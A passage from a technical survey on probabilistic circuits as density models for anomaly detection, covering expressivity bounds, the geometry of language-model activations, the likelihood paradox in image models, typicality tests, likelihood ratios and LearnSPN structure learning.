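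Stronger bounds hold for circuits with structured decomposability, in which all products follow one shared tree of splits. *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits* (De Colnet and Mengel, 2021) uses a function that multiplies together a factor 1 + max(xᵢ, xⱼ) for each edge of a graph. If a split separates the two ends of an edge, the factor's values form a table with rows (1, 2) and (2, 2). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so representing the table takes two products. If no other edges join the ends of the separated edges to each other, each further separated edge doubles the number of products, so 64 separated edges require 2⁶⁴. In some graphs every balanced split separates many such edges, and a structured-decomposable circuit then needs a size exponential in the number of variables, even if it may use negative constants. Without the structural conditions, a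 small arithmetic circuit can compute the function.

Allowing a small error does not, in general, avoid these blow-ups, as Leland and Choi (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For any error tolerance below ¼, finding an approximation whose marginals are easy to compute is NP-hard. They also give a family of distributions over n² binary variables that have decomposable circuits of size about n², but any circuit that is also deterministic and within a distance of about 1/16 of the target distribution has size exponential in n.

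Leland and Choi also show that two distributions can be very close in total variation distance and still differ by an arbitrarily large factor in the probability of some inputs. This is a serious problem for anomaly detection because a detector most needs accurate densities for rare inputs, which contribute almost nothing to the distance.

Many learning algorithms also restrict circuits to trees, in which no node has more than one parent. (This is a different condition from having one shared tree of variable splits.) A tree cannot reuse a node's value, so it needs a separate copy of the node for each use. Yin and Zhao (2024), in *On the Expressive Power of Tree-Structured Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that the resulting growth in size is less than exponential. They first rearrange a polynomial-size circuit over n variables so that its depth is proportional to log n, then duplicate the shared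 nodes, which gives a tree of size at most n^O(log n). If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, the limit for 4,096 variables would be 4,096¹², or about 10⁴³. It is not known whether trees need to be that large. Yin and Zhao prove that tree size must grow faster than any polynomial, but only for trees whose depth grows more slowly than log n.

None of these distributions resembles activations, so the theorems don't establish how large a circuit must be to model activations. A simpler bound gives more useful numbers.

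### How much dependence can cross a split

Suppose the root of a circuit mixes K products, and every product splits the variables into the same two groups, A and B. The mutual information between the groups,

I(A; B) = average of ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))],

measures how strongly they depend on each other, in units called nats. It is zero if they are independent. Otherwise, it is the amount by which the average NLL would rise if one modelled them as independent.

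Let Z be the hidden choice of product. Given Z, the groups A and B are independent, so A can carry information about B only through Z. Therefore

I(A; B) ≤ I(A; Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ ln K,

where H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which is largest when all K choices are equally likely. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) uses the same chain of inequalities for tables of probabilities, and notes that the resulting bound can be arbitrarily loose. The true number of products needed may thus be far above the minimum that the bound gives.

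Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have mutual information −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.83 nats when ρ = 0.9. If there are 64 such pairs, independent of one another, and the root puts the first member of every pair in A and the second in B, the mutual information across the split is 64 · 0.83 ≈ 53 nats. K must then be at least e⁵³, or about 10²³.

A smaller circuit pays for the shortfall in its fit. Write q for the density of a circuit with K products. Its average NLL exceeds the lowest possible value by

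average of ln [p_data / q] = I(A; B) − average of ln [q / (p_A · p_B)],

where the averages and the mutual information are over the data, and p_A and p_B are the data's marginals. The last term is at most ln K. To see why, draw Z for each data point from the circuit's posterior probabilities over its products. The term is then at most I(Z; A) + I(Z; B) − I(Z; A, B), which cannot exceed I(Z; A), and that is at most ln K. With a thousand products, ln K is 6.9, so the average NLL is at least 46 nats too high. With a million products, it is still at least 39 nats too high.

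The shortfall affects anomalies that break a correlation. For a single pair of positively correlated variables with unit variances, the true NLL of (2, −2) is 38 nats higher than that of (2, 2), but a model that treats the variables as independent gives both points the same NLL.

Keeping the members of each pair together removes the problem. The root can then be a product of 64 small circuits, one per pair, which don't need to share information. Each small circuit has to represent only the 0.83 nats between its two members. The bound requires at least three products for this, though a good fit would take more. The first members still share 53 nats with the second members, but 64 separate sum nodes represent it. The circuit's total size grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the number of products in the equivalent flat mixture grows exponentially.

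Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, prove a general version of this. Every structured-decomposable circuit can represent about as much interaction as a transformer across some division of the variables, but only across divisions that suit its tree. They also tested the effect on two datasets of synthetic sequences, one with dependencies between neighbouring tokens and the other with dependencies between distant ones. They built two circuits, one suited to each dataset, that differed only in the order of the variables at the leaves. The table gives the NLL per token on held-out data.

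| Dependencies in the data | Circuit pairing neighbours | Circuit pairing distant tokens | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbours | 3.16 | 6.28 | 3.02 |
| Between distant tokens | 6.30 | 3.14 | 3.02 |

A circuit nearly matched the transformer with the right order, but its NLL doubled with the wrong one. Real data can contain both kinds of dependency, so Zhao and colleagues joined circuits with different trees under one sum node, which keeps decomposability but gives up structured decomposability. On a mixture of the two synthetic datasets, this lowered the NLL from 6.22 to 5.43 when they trained the parts separately first, but only to 6.12 when they trained the whole from scratch. It didn't help on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Circuits with mixed splits are provably more expressive, but nobody has a reliable way to train them.

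The bound also applies to deep circuits as a whole. De Colnet and Mengel show that, for binary variables, a structured-decomposable circuit with s two-child nodes equals a sum of at most s products that all have the same balanced split. Martens and Medabalimi's flattening covers continuous variables, with s² in place of s. Depth therefore cannot help if the two sides of every balanced split share a great deal of information.

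### The geometry of activations

A circuit's ability to fit activations depends on whether some grouping of the coordinates keeps strongly dependent ones together. For images, the obvious choice is to group pixels by position, and *Probabilistic Neural Circuits* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) notes that pixels close together in the image should also be close together in the circuit. An activation's coordinates have no such layout, so coordinate 17 has no special relation to coordinate 18.

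A transformer's architecture doesn't favour any particular axes in the residual stream, so a concept need not align with a single coordinate. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If one rotates the stream and adjusts these matrices to match, the network computes the same function. (In models such as Llama, this also requires moving the normalization's scaling factors into the matrices.) Training can still favour certain axes, because common optimizers adjust each coordinate separately. But if concepts are directions, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, most of them will involve nearly all coordinates.

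**Correlation across coordinates.** A high-variance direction that involves all coordinates makes them all correlated, and every split of the coordinates divides it. Suppose an activation of 4,096 coordinates is Gaussian, with 64 randomly oriented directions in which its variance is 19 times that of the rest. An even split leaves about half of each direction on each side. For each direction, the best estimates of the activation's position from the two halves have a correlation of 0.9. Each direction contributes 0.83 nats, so the total is again about 53 nats. Regrouping the coordinates barely helps here, and even a random split into one third and two thirds leaves about 50 nats. The numbers 64 and 19 are illustrative, but real activations vary strongly along many directions at once.

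Letting products use different splits does not solve the problem either. If the circuit gives weight w to a product r, the circuit's density is at least w · r everywhere, so −ln w is at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence from r to the circuit's distribution. When that distribution is Gaussian, the smallest divergence that any product across a given split can achieve equals the mutual information across that split. If the mutual information is at least 40 nats across every balanced split, no product can have a weight above e⁻⁴⁰, so an exact representation needs more than 10¹⁷ products.

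A large mean activation, by contrast, is easy for a circuit to represent. Activations often point in broadly similar directions because they share a large mean, which the circuit can capture in the means of its leaves.

**Low intrinsic dimension.** Estimates based on the distances between neighbouring activations usually suggest that the data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full vector. A circuit with one-variable leaves benefits from this only if the surface lines up with the coordinate axes, because each product of Gaussian leaves is a Gaussian whose own axes are parallel to them. To follow a slanted sheet of thickness t without putting much probability outside it, these Gaussians must be about t wide in most directions. A flat mixture then needs about (L/t)^k of them to cover a sheet with k dimensions and length L in each. With k = 10 and L/t = 10, that is ten billion.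 If the sheet is curved, no single rotation can line it up with the axes.

Zhao and colleagues describe a related limit on sharp predictions. A circuit predicts one variable given the others with a weighted average of fixed leaf distributions, so its prediction can't be more concentrated than the most concentrated leaf. They tested this on hidden Markov models, a simple kind of circuit for sequences. Replacing the average with a softmax, the output function transformers use, lowered the NLL on all three of their text datasets.

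**Outlier dimensions.** In many transformers, a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest. A leaf has its own mean and standard deviation, so it can adapt to a coordinate that is always on a large scale. But these coordinates cause problems in preprocessing with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 has more variance than 4,095 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 combined, so the analysis will rank it first even if it is unrelated to the meaning of the text. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation beforehand prevents this.

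**Heavy tails.** A Gaussian leaf penalizes rare large values heavily. A value ten standard deviations from the mean adds 50 nats to the NLL, which may be enough to flag an otherwise ordinary input. Heavy tails in single coordinates are easy to fix, however. A Laplace distribution, whose log-density falls linearly, would add 14 nats, and a sum node that gives 1% of its weight to a second Gaussian ten times as wide would add about 7.

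Sometimes the whole vector is larger or smaller than usual, which makes all the coordinates dependent even if they are uncorrelated. Suppose a random factor multiplies 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, and the logarithm of the factor has a standard deviation of 0.5. The factor can then be estimated almost exactly from either half of the vector, and the halves have about 3.1 nats of mutual information. The bound requires only 23 products, because the coordinates share a single unknown number. In the earlier example they shared 64 such numbers, and each one multiplied the required number of products.

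**Few samples.** The covariance matrix of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 2,000 examples, at least 2,097 directions have no variance in the sample, so a Gaussian fitted to all the coordinates by maximum likelihood has an infinite density. Chance correlations also mislead algorithms that choose splits from the data. Even if all the coordinates were independent, the largest of the 8.4 million sample correlations would be about 0.12.

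One-variable leaves avoid the covariance matrix, but a mixture divides the examples among its components. With 100 equal components, each has about 20 examples for estimating 4,096 means and 4,096 standard deviations. For Gaussian data, the resulting errors raise the average NLL of new inputs by more than 200 nats. Tokens in a text collection far outnumber prompts, but activations from the same text resemble one another, so they count as fewer independent examples.

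### Choosing splits, rotating and projecting

The mildest remedy is to choose the tree of splits from the data. *Plastic tensor networks for interpretable generative modeling* (2025) does this for tensor trees, close relatives of structured-decomposable circuits. During training, the algorithm repeatedly takes a small part of the tree, tries the three possible ways of connecting it, and keeps the one with the lowest estimated mutual information across the new link. This would find the 64 pairs in the first example, but it would not help with directions that involve every coordinate.

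For those, one can change the coordinates before fitting the circuit. If y = Wx for an invertible matrix W, the density of x follows from the density of y:

NLL(x) = NLL(y) − ln |det W|.

The correction is the same for every input, so the result is a valid density and the ranking of inputs by NLL doesn't change. For a rotation, the correction is zero. Rotating the pair with correlation 0.9 by 45 degrees gives the independent variables (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. A single product of Gaussians can then represent the distribution exactly, which no finite mixture of axis-parallel Gaussians could do in the original coordinates.

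Whitening also divides each rotated variable by its standard deviation. The correction ln |det W| is then 0.83, the same number of nats that the sum nodes would otherwise have had to account for. After whitening, the circuit can easily compute marginals over the rotated variables but no longer over the original coordinates, which hardly matters for scoring complete activations. A more practical problem is that the standard deviations may be tiny and badly estimated, so dividing by them magnifies noise. Whitening also removes only linear correlation, so the circuit must still represent clusters, curved surfaces and shared scale.

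A projection goes further by keeping only some of the rotated variables, which reduces the number of parameters and the dependence that sum nodes have to represent. Nielsen and colleagues use a projection before fitting their circuit to language-model activations. The circuit still gives an exact density, but only for the projected vector. All activations with the same projection therefore get the same score, however far apart they are in the discarded directions.

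For the correlated pair, keeping only (x₁ + x₂)/√2 preserves 95% of the variance but can hide an extreme outlier. The point (3, −3) projects to 0, the most typical value, although it is more than 13 standard deviations from the mean in the discarded direction. The full density would have given it an NLL 90 nats higher than that of the mean. Anomalies often stand out most in directions where normal activations vary little, and projections chosen by variance discard those directions first. Using labelled anomalies to choose the directions keeps those that separate the known cases, but a new kind of anomaly may show up only in the discarded ones. Fitting a simple Gaussian to the discarded part and adding its NLL to the score can restore some sensitivity.

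### More expressive circuits

Another approach is to change the circuit itself, most simply by using leaves that cover several variables. A Gaussian leaf with a full covariance matrix represents correlation within its group directly. Dividing 4,096 coordinates into groups of 64 takes about 133,000 covariance entries per component, and sum nodes then only have to represent the dependence between groups. A single leaf over the whole vector, whose covariance is the sum of 64 shared directions and independent noise, works better for directions that involve every coordinate. It takes about 266,000 numbers and represents the earlier example exactly. Both kinds of leaf keep marginals and conditionals exact, but evaluation is slower and the probability of a box no longer has a simple formula. With leaves as large as the whole vector, the model is little more than an ordinary mixture of Gaussians.

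A squared circuit defines a density as c(x)²/Z, where c is a circuit with weights of either sign and Z is the integral of c². Squaring keeps the density nonnegative even where c is negative. Subtraction lets the model represent a low-density region directly instead of building the area around it from many positive pieces. Computing Z or a marginal requires multiplying the circuit by itself, which needs structured decomposability and takes up to quadratic time.

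Squaring a circuit raises the limit on mutual information across a split from ln K to only about 2 ln K. The square of a sum of K products has K(K + 1)/2 distinct products, and *Exploring the bounds on the positive semidefinite rank* (2017) proves that mutual information is at most the logarithm of a probability table's ordinary rank, which allows negative terms. For the 53-nat example, squaring lowers the required K from 10²³ to about 5 · 10¹¹, which is still out of reach. The exponential bound of de Colnet and Mengel also applies, because the square of a structured-decomposable circuit is another structured-decomposable circuit with negative constants. Some distributions do benefit greatly from a richer choice of weights. *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling* (2019) proves that using complex instead of real numbers can sometimes reduce the number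 of parameters by an arbitrarily large factor.

In an ordinary circuit, the weights of a sum node are the same for every input. Zuidberg Dos Martires orders the variables and uses a neural network to compute each node's weights from earlier variables. If group A comes before group B, the weights at every level inside B can depend on A. A and B therefore need not be independent even after the top-level choice is fixed, and the ln K bound no longer applies. Computing the density of a complete input still takes one pass, but marginals are easy to compute only if the ignored variables come at the end of the order. Sum-product-quotient networks, which add division nodes to represent conditional densities, have a similar restriction.

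A detector that scores complete activations does not need marginals, so this tradeoff does not hurt it. But if marginals are not needed, there is less reason to use a circuit instead of an autoregressive model or a flow.

Combining a circuit with a normalizing flow extends rotation to nonlinear transformations. A flow over the whole vector can remove dependencies between any coordinates, but it makes marginals hard to compute. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2026) describes an earlier hybrid that keeps marginals exact by requiring the transformations to respect the circuit's decomposition. Such a transformation acts separately on the two sides of a split, so it cannot change the mutual information between them, and the sum nodes still have to represent all of it.

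**Voronoi gates.** Sidheekh and Natarajan give each component a centre and assign each input to the component whose centre is nearest. The resulting regions, called Voronoi cells, usually have slanted boundaries that involve many variables, so integrals over them do not split at product nodes and are #P-hard to compute in general. Sidheekh and Natarajan therefore use a smaller box inside each cell and a larger box around it to get guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the normalizing constant and on marginals.

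These bounds loosen quickly as the dimension grows. The basic inner box extends from its centre by δ/(2√d) along each of d axes, where δ is the distance to the nearest other centre. If the centres formed a square grid in 4,096 dimensions, each side of the box would be 1/64 of the side of the cell, and the box would fill only 64⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶ of the cell's volume. Subdividing boxes tightens the bounds, but the computation required also grows quickly with dimension. Loose bounds are less of a problem for ranking inputs, because the unknown normalizing constant shifts every NLL by the same amount. They matter more in training, where the constant changes with the parameters.

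A second version restores exact inference by building each cell from separate cells over the groups of variables that the circuit splits. With two groups and K cells in each, computation increases by a factor of up to K², and no single cell boundary can depend on variables from both groups. Sidheekh and Natarajan compared both versions with ordinary circuits on eight synthetic datasets, each with only two or three dimensions. The unrestricted version's guaranteed lower bound on log-likelihood was often higher than the ordinary circuits' exact log-likelihood, while the exact version performed about as well as the ordinary circuits.

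## Why an unfamiliar input can receive a high likelihood

Density can fail as an anomaly score even when the model fits the data perfectly, because unfamiliar inputs can have a higher density than familiar ones. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can be extremely dense and still contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough.

### A Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions

Take 4,096 independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint distribution is a circuit with a single product node and 4,096 leaves, and its NLL is

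NLL(x) = ‖x‖² / 2 + 2,048 · log 2π,

where ‖x‖² is the squared length of x, the sum of its squared coordinates. The second term is about 3,764. The first is zero only at the zero vector, which is therefore the densest point.

The zero vector has the highest density under a 4,096-dimensional standard Gaussian, but samples almost never fall near it. Each squared coordinate of a sample has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared length has mean 4,096 and standard deviation √8,192 ≈ 91. A typical sample has a length near 64 and a negative log-likelihood near 5,812, about 2,048 nats above that of the zero vector. The probability that a sample has less than half the expected squared length is below 10⁻¹⁷¹.

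The reason is that the volume of a thin shell at distance r from the centre grows as r⁴⁰⁹⁵. Moving from r = 64 to r = 32 multiplies the density by e¹⁵³⁶ but divides the shell's volume by 2⁴⁰⁹⁵, or about e²⁸³⁸, so the inner shell contains far less probability.

Information theorists call the region where nearly all samples fall the typical set. It consists of the inputs whose NLL is within some tolerance ε of the average NLL, which is the entropy H. For this Gaussian the condition is

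½ · |‖x‖² − 4,096| ≤ ε.

With ε = 90, the typical set is a shell of points with lengths between about 62.6 and 65.4. It contains about 95% of samples and excludes the point where the density is highest.

Even if the model matches the distribution of familiar inputs exactly, a detector that flags only high NLLs would accept the zero vector and any typical sample shrunk to half its length. It can also fail on a whole distribution. If the anomalies come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.9 instead of 1, their average NLL is 389 nats lower than that of familiar inputs, and the AUROC is almost exactly 0.

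### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a second objection, which holds in any number of dimensions: density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. If f is an invertible function, the density of f(x) is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume there. For a linear map the divisor is the same everywhere, which is why rotation and whitening leave the ranking of inputs unchanged. For a nonlinear map it varies.

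Suppose a waiting time x has density e^(−x). The density is 0.99 at x = 0.01 and 0.37 at x = 1, so a detector based on density rates the shorter wait as more familiar. If we record log x instead, the density becomes x · e^(−x), which is 0.0099 for the shorter wait and still 0.37 for the longer one. The ranking reverses, although both densities are exact and describe the same events.

A change of coordinates can even give every input the same likelihood. Replacing each coordinate of the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian with its cumulative probability gives a uniform distribution on the unit cube, where every input has an NLL of 0. The new model is still a circuit with one product node. For dependent variables, Le Lan and Dinh use each variable's cumulative probability given the earlier ones. A typicality test also fails in these coordinates, because every input's NLL equals the entropy.

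An invertible change of coordinates can also produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. Let p(x) be the original density and s(x) the density we want x to have after the change, where s is continuous and bounded below by a positive number. Keep every coordinate except the last, and replace that one with the integral of p/s from 0 to its current value. The new coordinate's derivative with respect to the old one is p/s, so the new density is p / (p/s) = s. Requiring the transformed data to follow a standard Gaussian doesn't solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions a continuous invertible map can leave the distribution unchanged and still swap the densities of any two chosen points.

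Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the problem with an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white. Nearly all the others are shades of black, spread over a region of colour space with a thousand times the volume of the white region. The white pixels therefore have the same density as the black ones, even though they stand out to the eye. The pixels with a different density are a rare dark grey that is hard to distinguish from black.

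Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reply in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that anomalies the true distribution cannot produce remain detectable in any coordinates, because no invertible map can give positive density to a point whose density is zero. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. A circuit with Gaussian leaves also has positive density everywhere, so testing for zero density would not detect any anomalies.

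A more practical reply is that a good representation supplies the coordinates. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a density model to a classifier's features and found that the classifier's errors tended to occur where that density was low. For language-model activations, the network's own operations can guide the choice of coordinates. Later layers apply matrices to the residual stream, and linear maps don't affect the ranking. But Llama's layers first rescale each vector to a standard size, so one could just as reasonably model the rescaled vector. Halving an activation would then leave its NLL unchanged, whereas under the Gaussian above it lowers a typical NLL by 1,536 nats.

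Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies even to features that retain only relevant information, because re-expressing those features can also change their densities. The features may also omit what makes an input unfamiliar. *Position*, a critique of detectors built on supervised classifiers, describes a cat–dog classifier that confidently mislabels an aeroplane. A representation can make density useful for detecting anomalies, but only tests on actual anomalies can show that it does.

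### The likelihood paradox in image models

These objections drew attention because of a surprising experimental result. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. They measured NLL in bits per dimension, using base-2 logarithms and dividing by the number of pixel values. The average was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 for SVHN. Over 3,072 pixel values, this means the average log-likelihood was about 2,290 nats higher for the house numbers than for the new CIFAR-10 images.

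A flow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than new clothing images. The digits averaged 1.83 bits per dimension and the clothing 2.96, where lower means more likely. Variational autoencoders and autoregressive models had the same problem. It was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five flows didn't remove it. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but the reverse did not happen with a flow trained on house numbers. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihoods, at 0.59 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

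An input's NLL in bits is its length under ideal compression. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) points out that a model can therefore compress another dataset better than the one it was trained on. In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola, Braun and colleagues found that exact marginals did not make circuits robust to unfamiliar images either, though they scored the entropy of class predictions instead of density.

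### Rival explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. If two datasets have the same mean, the average log-likelihood of the unfamiliar one exceeds that of the training data by approximately

½ · Tr[C · (Σ_unfamiliar − Σ_training)],

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, C is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log-density at the mean, and the Σ's are covariance matrices. For the standard Gaussian, C is minus the identity matrix, and the formula gives exactly the 389 nats of the earlier example. House numbers have about the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance, so they "sit inside" it. For a simplified flow that stretches volume equally everywhere, the formula favours SVHN whatever the parameters. As it predicts, moving pixel values towards grey raised an image's likelihood.

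Studies have found that simple images can receive high likelihoods. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues reported a correlation below −0.9 between an image's compressed size and its log-likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10. They also found that the likelihood of random noise rose with each step of smoothing. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues attributed high likelihoods to the background of an image. Likelihood under their FashionMNIST model had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels. Likelihood under their model of bacterial DNA depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C.

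These findings show which inputs receive high likelihoods, but not whether the true distribution is also dense there or the model is wrong. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) compares the paradox to a high-dimensional Gaussian, whose density is highest at the centre even though samples almost never fall there. On this view, images of house numbers lie in a dense region outside the model's typical set, which would explain why the CIFAR-10 model never generates them. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same mismatch between the typical set and the densest region.

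Zhang and colleagues argue that the high likelihood is an error in the model. They assume that sampling from the real source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, so the true density there should be zero. They concede that nobody can test this assumption, but they show that a small error is enough to give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than real ones. Suppose the data are uniform over a million images, and a model moves 1% of the probability onto 10,000 other images. Each of those 10,000 is now slightly more probable than each real image, but the model generates them only 1% of the time, and its average NLL on real data rises by only 0.01 nats. With fewer unfamiliar images, the necessary error is even smaller.

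If the error lies in the model, better training should help. Zhang and colleagues trained an autoregressive model to assign low likelihood to specific unfamiliar images while still assigning high likelihood to its own data. Nielsen and colleagues use labelled hallucinations in a similar way. Such training shows only that a model can learn to reject the kinds of anomaly included in its training.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) largely agrees with Zhang and colleagues and explains why the error favours simple data. It illustrates this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, which is also a small circuit. The familiar component has standard deviations (σ, σ, τ) and the unfamiliar one (τ, σ, τ), where τ is much smaller than σ, so the first is nearly a flat sheet and the second nearly a line. If σ = 1, τ = 0.0001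 and the line has a weight of 0.001, the density at the line's centre is ten times the density at the sheet's centre. But a cube of side 0.02 around the line's centre contains only about an eighth as much probability as a cube of the same size around the sheet's centre.

A point's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the distribution extends around it, which is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the line. Data of lower dimension occupy less volume, so a model can give them very high density while assigning them almost no probability. For data of higher dimension to be that dense, they would need enough probability to appear in the model's samples, so the paradox arises only when the unfamiliar data have the lower dimension. Kamkari and colleagues accept an input as familiar only if both its likelihood and its estimated local dimension are high, and this matched or beat the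 best earlier detectors built on the same flows and diffusion models. To explain why real datasets such as SVHN receive the extra density, they cite earlier evidence that the likelihoods from flows depend heavily on local pixel patterns, which many kinds of image share.

The explanations are compatible. Even a perfect model can fail when anomalies fall where familiar inputs could also occur, as with the narrower Gaussian. When anomalies fall elsewhere, slight errors in the model can still cause it to fail. The 2026 paper *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* still treats the paradox as a limit on likelihood scores, so it compares likelihoods at many nodes of a circuit over batches of inputs.

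### Typicality tests

A typicality test flags inputs whose NLL is unusual in either direction. For a batch of M inputs, the score of Nalisnick and colleagues is

|(NLL(x₁) + … + NLL(x_M)) / M − H|,

and for M = 1 it is simply |NLL(x) − H|. They estimate H as the average NLL of the training data, which worked markedly better than using the model's own samples, and set the threshold by resampling held-out data. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches. It had no power when the two sets of likelihoods overlapped almost completely, as they did for one flow trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10.

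In the Gaussian example, the test flags the zero vector, whose NLL is 45 standard deviations below the average. But it passes the vector (64, 0, …, 0), because its squared length is exactly the average, 4,096, even though its first coordinate is 64 standard deviations from the mean. Zhang and colleagues prove that any score has this kind of weakness. A score reduces each input to one number, so some other distribution produces the same distribution of scores as the familiar one, and no threshold can separate the two.

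The typical set is a questionable definition of what is familiar. If each of many independent binary variables is 1 with probability 0.75, the all-ones sequence is the most probable but lies outside the typical set. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. Typicality tests may work on images because they detect inputs to which the model wrongly assigns a high likelihood.

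### Ratios and complexity corrections

The likelihood ratio compares two models:

score(x) = −log p(x) + log p_background(x).

The ratio of the model density to a background density avoids the change-of-variables objection, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Plain negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the special case with a background that is uniform in the chosen coordinates but not in all others. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik therefore defend the ratio as a principled method and not merely a fix.

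Ren and colleagues train the background model, which has the same architecture, on corrupted data, typically with 10–20% of the pixels or DNA letters replaced at random. The corruption destroys meaningful structure but preserves overall statistics, so the ratio should cancel what the two models share. They tuned the corruption on a different set of unfamiliar data from the one in the final test.

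Serrà and colleagues use a general-purpose image compressor as the background:

S(x) = NLL(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A compressor that uses L bits in total implicitly assigns a probability of 2^(−L), so S is also a likelihood ratio. The table gives AUROCs from both papers.

| Correction | Training data (model) | Unfamiliar data | NLL alone | Corrected |
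|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background model | FashionMNIST (PixelCNN++) | MNIST digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Background model | CIFAR-10 (PixelCNN++) | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Background model | Bacterial DNA (LSTM) | Later-discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| Compressor | CIFAR-10 (Glow) | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Compressor | CIFAR-10 (Glow) | CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Compressor | CIFAR-10 (PixelCNN++) | TinyImageNet | 0.642 | 0.589 |

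The correction helps most on simple images, where plain likelihood performed worst. The gains are modest on DNA and on photographs that resemble the training data, and in one case the correction made detection worse.

A likelihood ratio also depends on a guess about the anomalies. In the Gaussian example, using the distribution with standard deviation 0.9 as the background gives the best possible detector for samples from that distribution. But its anomaly score falls as the squared length grows, so it would rate samples with standard deviation 1.1 as more familiar than the real data. Activations also have no standard compressor like those for images, so one would have to fit a background density to some broader collection of activations.

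### What a circuit computes exactly

One pass through each of two circuits gives their exact likelihood ratio, even if the circuits have different structures. If the background variables are known, a single circuit is enough, because it can compute the likelihood of the remaining variables given the background. Choosing the background still requires data or judgment.

A typicality test also needs the entropy H, which normally has to be estimated from samples unless the circuit is deterministic. In the Gaussian example, the NLL has a standard deviation of 45, so 10,000 samples are enough to estimate H to within about half a nat. A harder problem is that H describes the circuit's distribution rather than the data's. If the circuit fits poorly, the NLLs of real inputs may centre on a different value, and a test calibrated on the circuit's samples would flag ordinary inputs. Calibrating on held-out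 data avoids this problem and also provides the threshold.

Structured-decomposable circuits can compute the average density of their own samples exactly, but that average is a poor substitute for entropy. For the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, the average density is e⁶²⁸ times that of a typical sample, because extremely rare samples near the centre dominate the average.

Circuits with one-variable leaves can also compute the exact probability of a small box around an input. This is closer to the quantity that matters in Kamkari and colleagues' explanation, because a box contains little probability if the dense region inside it has little volume. Comparing two box sizes shows how fast the probability grows with the box's size, which gives a version of the local dimension without sampling. However, the result depends on the box's widths, and choosing them still means choosing coordinates.

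## How circuits are trained and how well they fit data

Training a circuit involves choosing its structure and fitting its parameters, and how well the circuit fits the data depends on both. The structure is the graph and the variables that each node covers. The parameters are the weights of the sum nodes and the means, variances or probabilities in the leaves.

### Choosing a structure

Most algorithms that learn a structure from data are variations of LearnSPN, according to Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*. LearnSPN treats the data as a table with a row for each example and a column for each variable, and it builds the circuit from the root down:

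1. If the table has only one column, fit a leaf to it and stop.
2. Otherwise, test the columns for independence. If they fall into groups with no detectable dependence between them, create a product node with one child per group and repeat the procedure on each group's columns.
3. If the columns don't separate, cluster the rows into groups of similar examples. Create a sum node with one child per cluster, weight each child by its share of the rows, and repeat the procedure on each cluster.

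Suppose half of 1,000 rows lie near (0, 0) and half near (10, 10). The two columns are strongly dependent, so the algorithm clusters the rows and creates a sum node with two children, each with a weight of 0.5. Within each cluster the columns look independent, so each child becomes a product of two leaves.

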